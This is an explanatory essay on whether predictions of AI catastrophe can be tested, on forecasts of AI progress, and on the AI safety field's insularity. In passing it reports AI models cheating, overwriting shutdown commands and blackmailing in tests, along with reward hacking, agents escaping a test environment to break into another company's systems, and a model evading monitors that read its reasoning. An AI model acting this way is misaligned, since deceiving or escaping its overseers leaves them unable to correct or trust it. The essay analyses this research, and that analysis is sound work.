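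Later studies avoid some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues described. Vaid wrote down predictions beforehand and changed single sentences and labels to see which mattered. The AI Security Institute estimated how often its monitor missed cheating. But automated graders remain a weak point. Vaid's graders didn't know which experimental condition a program came from, but they were language models. Companies also still control much of the access to the strongest systems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom set out to test, outside Anthropic, the company's finding that models which learn to cheat during training go on to misbehave more widely. They released their code and some of the models.

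Researchers have also dropped methods that performed badly. Many safety researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether they helped to detect harmful requests, found that simpler methods worked better, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Transformer later reported that the company was pulling back from some of its work on the inner mechanisms of models. String theorists have had no comparable chance to learn that a favourite tool doesn't work. As with MIRI's abandoned research, the setback changed how people studied the danger but gave them little reason to think it was smaller.

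## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

Experiments can show that current AI models cheat or overwrite a shutdown command, but they can't show directly whether a far more capable system would kill everyone. Some critics say that nothing could show this. Their criticism applies most strongly to the central claim of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than people at nearly all mental work, everyone on Earth will die.

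### The case that everyone would die

Programmers train a language model with gradient descent rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This procedure makes many small changes to the billions of numbers inside a network, each meant to improve its score on training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares build on the old worry that networks with very different goals could score equally well, so developers can't predict which goals they will get. Like others, they compare training to evolution, whose results, such as people's love of ice cream, would have been hard to foresee.

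An unintended goal might cause only odd behaviour in a weak system, but a superintelligence could pursue that goal without restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill people as a side effect, and they consider its preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

A review in Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can gather evidence on the difficulty of alignment now and can observe the period before superhuman AI as it unfolds, but they can find out conclusively whether a misaligned superintelligence would win only by building one.

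### The Mechanize critique

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no real evidence for their theory and have protected it from evidence that might count against it. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the critics being wrong, but readers can check most of their claims against Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

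They accept that nobody could be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory about training should also make predictions about models that companies have already trained. In the chapter with their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented AI company, and present almost no research.

An online appendix to the book lists real cases. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots reinforced some users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect such behavior if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, flatter and hate, so these cases fit human drives better.

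*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line reply on LessWrong, mentions a GPT-4o persona obsessed with spirals, which is harder to recognize as human. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected more simply that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster. So human-like drives are not especially reassuring, but they do count against the book's explanation, because a model that picks up human vices from human writing is behaving fairly predictably given its training data.

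Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. One reader replied that developers adjust every connection only through a fairly simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by trial and error, so their control is much less precise than it sounds.

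Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most of the goals that would make an AI act friendly would turn out badly if it pursued them with full force. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had criticized this kind of counting argument five years earlier in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody should expect to fly in such a plane, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The risk depends on whether the process that produces AI systems tends towards harmless ones. Experiments can help answer that question. Training on insecure code made models hostile on unrelated subjects, which is some evidence that the process is less predictable than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

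### Old theories and new evidence

The most damaging part of the critique concerns past predictions. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make such capable systems behave in a friendly way. When both happened, the two said their theory had always allowed for them. Other critics add that Yudkowsky once expected a small team to write a self-improving program, and that he underestimated neural networks and computing power. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

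Some defenders credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with predicting the failures that language models now show, such as reward hacking. A reader of the Forum copy disputed this by citing a paper from 1998, two years before Yudkowsky founded the organization that became MIRI. The researchers had trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal, rewarding it for getting closer without penalizing it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. A correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory if people who never held the theory expected the same thing.

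Defenders have a better case when they cite predictions about the general importance of AI. When MIRI began, few people thought human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes, and many who dismissed the idea now take it for granted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people who had denied such AI was coming later accepted that it was, then called the remaining disagreement unfalsifiable.

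### Only one attempt

Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works for AI only while systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals. In their view, researchers can test their ideas only on these weaker systems, but the ideas must work at the first attempt on a system that would succeed at either if it tried.

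Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp line. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. People could notice problems during that time and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more obedient in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without finding a general solution to alignment. Garfinkel likewise expected that, if progress was gradual, AI systems would fail or deceive their designers in minor ways before they could do so disastrously.

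Defenders reply that some system will still be the first that could win if it tried, however many weaker ones come before it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising hostile dragons, which would be just as deadly as adults whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them less deadly.

It is almost trivially true that there will be a first time, but this gives the argument little support. For example, the first passenger flight of a new airliner is also a first time, and engineers expect it to go well because they understand how the test flights relate to it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the lessons from weaker systems failing in the new situation. Those lessons might fail because the stronger system would be the first with anything to gain from rebelling. S.K. points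 out that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile goals would have no reason to act on those goals yet.

Recent events don't settle the dispute. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Barnett and colleagues could have called this the kind of limited failure that people notice and learn from, and Yudkowsky could have said that developers were still being surprised by systems much easier to control than a superintelligence.

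### What it means to call a theory unfalsifiable

The book's thesis is falsifiable in the usual sense, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive long afterwards. When Barnett and colleagues call it unfalsifiable, they mean that it makes no distinctive predictions about anything that happens sooner.

Before the book came out, Barnett had argued to Kokotajlo that anyone confident enough to predict doom should be able to use the same understanding of AI to make new predictions about what would come before it. Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If an alarming theory and a reassuring one both predict that AI systems will seem friendly until very late, observing friendly systems tests neither, and for now the reassuring theory is as unfalsifiable as the alarming one.

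Bayes' rule shows what this means in practice. Suppose someone considers the two theories equally likely. The reassuring theory gives a 95% chance that next year's models will behave well, and the alarming theory gives 90%. If the models do behave well, the probability of the alarming theory falls only slightly:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

If the alarming theory had given good behaviour only a 50% chance, its probability would have fallen to about 34%. The reassurance we can take from a year of well-behaved chatbots therefore depends on what the theory predicted, and its supporters have often left that unclear.

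The same rule forbids becoming more worried whatever happens, for example by treating bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deceit. If the models behave badly, the probability of the alarming theory rises from 50% to 67%. If they behave well, it falls only slightly, but good behaviour is much more likely under both theories, so the expected probability stays at 50%. MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic over the years, so if they reasoned correctly, they must have seen evidence that could have turned out differently and made them less pessimistic. One person who shared their pessimism listed reasons such as other researchers' repeated bad arguments and visibly flawed plans. These are real observations, but they are about people who work on AI, not AI systems.

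Kokotajlo's account leaves out that some claims are easier to refute than others. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on what intelligence makes possible implied that an AI could earn money and win people over. A chatbot that failed to win people over would not have refuted this, since a later one might have succeeded. Such predictions have no deadline, so readers can count the ones that come true but not the ones that fail.

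Defenders of MIRI say that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Nobody can predict the moves of a leading chess program, but it will certainly beat a human. Barnett accepted the examples but not the comparison. Physicists have measured half-lives, and chess players know what counts as winning and that both sides want to win. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a superintelligence would want, or whether its relations with people would resemble a game that one side must lose.

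Other examples favour Barnett. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week, and climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040. It would be odd to know an outcome in detail and nothing about the events leading up to it. But the less detailed the predicted outcome, the less reason there is to expect predictions about those earlier events. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% is claiming knowledge, and should be able to predict more of what happens beforehand than someone who puts it at 10% because nobody understands these systems.

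*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question that a reader of Bostrom posted on LessWrong, raises a different difficulty. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe many routes to disaster, so whenever evidence closes one, another "will pop up". There can be many routes to disaster, just as there are many ways to crash a car, but ruling one out should lower the estimated risk. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of leading to disaster, the total risk is about 66%, and it should fall to 51% once evidence rules one out. Someone whose estimate stays at 66% is either replacing the lost route with a new one or didn't base the estimate on the routes to begin with.

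### When good behaviour misleads

Every day, millions of people use AI systems in situations that never came up in training. Barnett and colleagues point out that people rarely, if ever, catch these systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the systems to sound friendly, so sounding friendly reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is absurd without specific evidence.

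Yudkowsky had already written a parable about this in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. A salesman for an investment fund tells customers to ignore complicated theories and look at the facts. Every investor who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. A sceptic suspects that the fund is a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones. The payments don't show whether the fund is honest, because an honest fund and a fraudulent one would both have made them. The salesman also boasts that his prediction is falsifiable, since he promises 144% again, while the sceptic can't say when the fund will collapse. The sceptic replies that the theory that a coin always lands heads is much easier to refute than the theory that it is fair, but that this is no reason to believe every coin always lands heads.

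Yudkowsky then imagines AI systems developing in stages. The first are too simple to have dangerous plans. The next talk about foolish plans until their developers train them to stop. Later systems are clever enough to hide their goals, so people looking only at their behaviour would see nothing wrong. The final systems act because they expect to win.

The parable works because readers already know a lot about investment. Returns of 20% every year are extremely hard to achieve honestly, and many funds that promised them were frauds. Most people also know from experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Both sides therefore agree, whether or not they notice it, that when two explanations fit the same behaviour, one has to ask which was more likely to begin with. They disagree about whether an AI system is more like the fund or the colleague, and there are no past superintelligences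 to compare it with. One reviewer of the parable looked for AI companies that had made the salesman's argument and found none, so the parable may be a better reply to a bad argument than to the one companies make.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the practical side of this problem in *AI safety seems hard to measure*. An AI system might learn to pass safety tests instead of becoming safe, much as Lance Armstrong passed drug tests for years while he was doping. Its behaviour while people are in charge may also not predict what it would do if they weren't, just as two of King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Karnofsky compared experiments on today's models to testing medicines on mice, and he worried that future systems might be so far beyond human ability that nobody could prepare for them by studying earlier ones.

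Karnofsky's comparison with Armstrong leads to a testable prediction. If AI systems are learning to pass tests, they should get better at recognizing them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's rankings, but that result is less reassuring if the model could detect that it was in a simulation.

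This finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has hidden goals. As Summerfield and colleagues had warned, a model can tell tests from ordinary conversations without understanding its own situation, and a capable model should more easily notice when a scenario looks artificial. The important question is whether it behaves worse when it doesn't think it is being tested. Researchers can investigate this by making tests more realistic, monitoring real use, or suppressing the internal activity that goes with recognizing a test. If behaviour stayed the same as models became more capable, that would be evidence against the idea that they are hiding something. If it became steadily worse, the alarming theory would have passed a test that it could have failed. This method may stop working once a system can recognize even well-disguised tests, but researchers can start using it before a superintelligence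 exists.

### Before the event and after it

Predictions of AI catastrophe include some claims that cannot be tested even in principle, some that can be tested only once it is too late for the result to be useful, and some that researchers can test now.

| Claim | When evidence could count against it |
|---|---|
| Present training methods often produce behaviour that developers didn't intend | Now |
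| AI systems behave worse when they don't suspect a test | Now, as long as researchers can still fool them |
| AI will become uncontrollable too quickly for people to correct mistakes | While it is happening |
| A superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | Only after someone builds one |
| A superintelligence would have hidden hostile goals that it never acted on and nobody could detect | Never |

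Hardly anyone worries about the last claim for its own sake, because a goal that never affected anything would do no harm. The claim that everyone would die, by contrast, is a definite prediction about the world, but people could only ever see it refuted, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it were true.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", are harder to classify. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with those of John Graunt, a merchant who in 1662 used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Anyone who doubted him could check the next year's records. If someone puts the risk from AI at 30%, both survival and extinction are compatible with the estimate. There is also no obvious group of similar events to compare it with, since AI might belong with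 new technologies or species extinctions, or might have no precedent. Published estimates run from 0% to nearly 100%.

A single outcome can still be good evidence of which forecaster to trust. If one forecaster puts the risk from superintelligence at 15% and another puts it at 99%, the first considers survival 85 times as likely as the second does, so survival would strongly favor the first. The most extreme forecasts are therefore the easiest to refute. This is little help to governments now, because they must make their decisions before the outcome is known.

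The Cosmos Institute recommends replacing such estimates with narrower predictions, such as which training methods will make models deceptive, and says that AI safety researchers already do this in their daily work. It also points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one, by funding several approaches at once and favouring cheap, reversible measures. This is sensible advice for spending a research budget, but it helps less with decisions such as whether to ban superintelligence, which depend heavily on how likely disaster is, even if nobody can measure it. Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20% and opposed a halt because he expected great benefits, including far fewer deaths from disease and old age. Someone who accepted his estimate but valued those benefits less might support one.

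### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasts about how fast AI will improve are much easier to check than these extinction forecasts, and there are now enough of them to compare.

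Participants also answered questions with much earlier deadlines, which the institute scored in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across the whole tournament, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the scores didn't establish whose extinction estimates deserved more trust.

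Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months, including in his own forecasts. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that encourages people to work on AI risk. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18.

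Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. They reached 94% by September.

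Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated scores on cybersecurity tasks by 20 percentage points but were fairly close on most other tests. So "almost everyone" is too strong for 2025. Much of the surprise in mathematics came in 2026, when the FrontierMath score more than doubled in nine months.

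People worried about AI have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, gave dated predictions of how AI might become superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They had expected the best score on a test of software repairs to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. They also admitted that an error in one of their published graphs had made progress look slower by comparison.

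Lifland and Kokotajlo used the results to revise their timetable, so this part of the case for worrying about AI gets feedback. They graded their own predictions, and some of the quantities, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, were estimates. But they had written the predictions down in advance, and anyone who disagreed with the grades could recalculate them.

### From speed to danger

Judging by Todd's evidence, correct forecasts of the pace of AI don't distinguish very well between people who worry about its dangers and people who don't, so they give only limited reason to trust someone's view of those dangers. Company leaders made the best forecasts, and although some of them also warn about catastrophe, they are building the technology as fast as they can. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to transform the economy but think the argument for extinction is worthless. The forecasts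 count mainly against people who thought AI would amount to little.

For a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other.

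One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. Evidence before 2030 could therefore shift both sides a little, but able people who looked hard for a decisive test couldn't find one.

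Both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking by 2100. They disagreed mainly because the sceptics expected harmful changes to take longer and thought people would have time to respond. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

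Faster progress matters to that disagreement because it leaves less time to find and correct mistakes. Any sceptics who gave a low risk partly because they expected decades of gradual adjustment should raise their estimate after 2026, though they needn't raise it to anything like 99%. A faster arrival doesn't make a system's goals any more or less friendly, and even very rapid gains in ability have taken time to change the world outside the computer. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

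The forecasts also weaken one common reason for dismissing the danger, the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction. That estimate carried weight because they had an excellent record on other subjects, but they still badly underestimated AI. Their estimate may still be right, since they had good reason to doubt that any single cause would kill every human being. But their record supports it less than it seemed to in 2022.

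## Whether AI safety researchers face outside criticism

Experiments and graded forecasts can correct a community only if its members listen to people who point out what went wrong. Several observers, including some who are friendly to AI safety, think the field is insulated from its critics.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two ways a community can lose the benefit of outside opinion. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear relevant voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends all follow avant-garde art will hear about every new show but may miss a political crisis. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. If a cult leader warns followers that outsiders will call them lunatics, each insult confirms the warning and the group becomes very hard to argue with.

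Supplying the missing information ends a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. If AI safety researchers are in a bubble, they would be unaware of published work that bears on their own, and would use it once they learned of it. Researchers in an echo chamber would know the critics' arguments but dismiss them because of who makes them. Nguyen points out that data on what people read can reveal only a bubble. For example, social scientists found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites, but this doesn't show whether the readers trust those sites.

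A direct test would show researchers the same criticism, attributed to either a respected colleague or an unknown outsider, and compare how seriously they took it. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI safety researchers. Even a clear difference would not show that their distrust of outsiders was unjustified, since distrust is sometimes deserved. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, who had good reason to distrust most people nearby.

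Some people defend epistemic bubbles, though *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that people should always try to escape them. Thomas Kuhn's case for scientists writing only for colleagues who share their assumptions is close to such a defence, at least for people who can keep correcting their errors with instruments.

### Methods that others had already invented

The best evidence of a bubble comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. Researchers who study language processing had been examining the insides of language models since about 2016, and had a popular workshop for this work from 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a second community then formed alongside them. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", was working on image recognition, where the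 approach was new. His successors moved to language models, where much of the approach was already in use. Many had come from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might endanger humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many language researchers did not know they existed.

Some of the resulting mistakes were only about credit. Researchers use activation patching to see which parts of a model affect its answer, by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

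Other gaps in researchers' knowledge of earlier work could have done more harm. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity. Language researchers had found that, without proper controls, probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who reinvented probes without reading that work would have to rediscover the flaw. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that sparse autoencoders, the tools that disappointed Google DeepMind's researchers in 2025, share many of these weaknesses. Those researchers might have expected less of the tools if they had known the older literature.

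Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community and have an interest in who gets the credit, but anyone can check the dates. They also acknowledge that the language conferences' rules on preprints discouraged newcomers.

The mechanistic researchers' isolation then seems to have broken down. Language researchers complained on social media in 2023, one of them joking that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". They invited mechanistic researchers to their workshop to discuss the divide, and were invited to speak at mechanistic meetings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a clash that led to a productive dialogue. By November 2026, Saphra had co-written a survey of the whole subject, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), with 26 others, including Yoshua Bengio and a researcher affiliated with Anthropic. The survey traces the subject's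 history to well before the forums, to work such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 1986, and describes how the scattered communities "increasingly converged".

Some of that convergence came from outsiders adopting the newcomers' label rather than newcomers accepting criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the label appeals to people because students need advisers, "there is free pizza", and funders need people to fund.

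### Why researchers skipped the conferences

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had been urging safety researchers outside universities to submit their work to machine learning conferences. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several of these conversations into one. The researchers first told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he said that strangers might have useful expertise, they replied that they didn't know how to write such papers. In the end they admitted that they were too busy and that nobody wanted to do it.

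Krueger added, as a cynical afterthought, that leaving work unpublished protects its author from competition, because newcomers have to approach the author and more skilled competitors are less likely to show that the work is wrong. He said he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

His post is a stylized account of a few conversations, and it leaves out researchers at universities and the large AI companies. The moat was its least convincing part. Readers objected that forum posts are free while many journals charge, and that posting an idea without publishing a paper makes it easier for others to take the credit. One reader thought it far more likely that researchers found academic writing boring and so exaggerated its burden. Another defended the researchers' choice, estimating that writing conference papers could halve some people's useful research output. Someone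 replied that researchers easily mistake their work for progress when reviewers would quickly have rejected it for repeating work the researchers had never read.

Peer review in computer science also has problems. Transformer describes unpaid, overworked reviewers who increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a major conference, condemned the practice and also had to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research compared to three years in other fields. Forum readers respond much sooner, and in public. A former neuroscientist commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish* called waiting for journal reviews "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

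Speed and openness don't help much if the readers all know the same things. Peer review has its faults, but it puts a paper in front of readers the author didn't choose. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and having a job in alignment isn't enough. An error that would be obvious to a specialist in a neighbouring subject could go unnoticed there, even after many comments. One outsider complained under Krueger's post that people were discussing a way to apply the study of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

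### Peer-reviewed work since 2020

Safety research is no longer scarce at the conferences Krueger had in mind. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
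| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, where most reviewers have no particular connection to effective altruism or LessWrong. Some forum writers probably learned to publish and some established academics probably took up the subject, but the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The count also leaves out forum posts and preprints, so it can't show what proportion of safety research now goes through peer review.

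Reviewers have seen much less of the work that critics doubt most. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards, or training methods. Silva and Oduro assigned only 28 to scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and controlling models that may be working against their developers. The true number is probably higher. They gave each paper one main topic based on its title and abstract, so a paper largely about detecting deception could have been counted under interpretability. Still, the parts of AI safety with the most outside review seem to be those closest to ordinary machine learning.

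Review is also a weaker check than replication. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. A paper announcing a new result can seldom cite a replication of it, and Navaie did not compare these papers with other machine learning papers.

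### Money and friendship

Transformer is more worried about who funds the research and how well the researchers know each other. Government science agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment, so nonprofit groups rely mostly on donors with ties to effective altruism. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, which compiles other people's estimates, puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving gave $205 million in about two years, so it provides most of the money if the two figures cover roughly the same work. They may not, because Coefficient's total includes grants to universities and individuals.

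Transformer's main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. But someone who expects to need a grant from a colleague's spouse has a reason to soften criticism, and outsiders can't tell whether they have done so.

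Concentrated funding can also narrow what people study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, many researchers may have chosen the same method because a few people with money favored it, and its popularity is poor evidence that it works.

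Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. So the field's most prominent donor was funding a publication that criticized the field's dependence on that donor. This is some evidence that the donor tolerates criticism, but it is weak because readers can't see articles that a nervous editor might have dropped.

New funders don't necessarily bring new methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that grant programmes run by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute mainly support technical alignment research, and says that training fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity". But cost could explain much of this. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Silva and Oduro found studies of people in about 1% of safety papers, compared with 10.5% of AI ethics papers.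 A community with no prejudice against social scientists might still produce few such studies if it had little time and money for each project.

Many safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live with, work with and date only people in the same circles. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that choosing an acquaintance was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. This is understandable for one employer, but if everyone does it, people with a different education will find it hard to get in, and most newcomers will resemble the people already there.

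### A community that trains its own experts

Ahmed and colleagues studied how these habits keep the field going in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), which covers online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. By then, the same community has supplied the student's reading, friends and professional advice.

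Agreement within such a community can be weak evidence even if its members reached their views independently. In an example from Nguyen, someone who believes in the Paleo diet picks trusted friends because they believe in it too. Their unanimous support adds almost no evidence for the diet, because the method of choosing them guaranteed it. Reading groups and career programmes select people less directly, but the effect is similar when doubters drop out.

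Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine others in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusual. Physics students, for example, also get their textbooks, friends and career advice from physicists. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and "the consolidation of power", and according to the description of a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she sees the field as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

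Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, giving the community it described a chance to respond. The thread had three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and another reader suggested improving the formatting. The comments didn't discuss Ahmed's argument, though they also didn't attack her motives, as members of an echo chamber might have done.

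### Signs of distrust

There is some evidence of a real echo chamber. A commenter on Krueger's post said that Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia" had set alignment research back by spreading well beyond his own organization. Specialized jargon is common on the forums, and Nguyen lists it as one way an echo chamber sets its members apart. At least one person who shared MIRI's pessimism cited other people's repeated bad arguments as a reason for it. That can be reasonable, since poor arguments from the people building AI suggest that they haven't thought carefully about its dangers. But if members judge an argument bad mainly because it is reassuring, every objection would make them more confident, which Nguyen calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

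There is more evidence that AI safety researchers engage with criticism. MIRI answered Cegłowski point by point and conceded that testing was a serious problem. Krueger published his complaint on the Alignment Forum itself, where a later reviewer endorsed it and reported "significant movement in this direction" over the previous two years. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* criticized the community's insularity. Some of the most detailed criticism of research on scheming came from the AI Security Institute, which does safety research itself.

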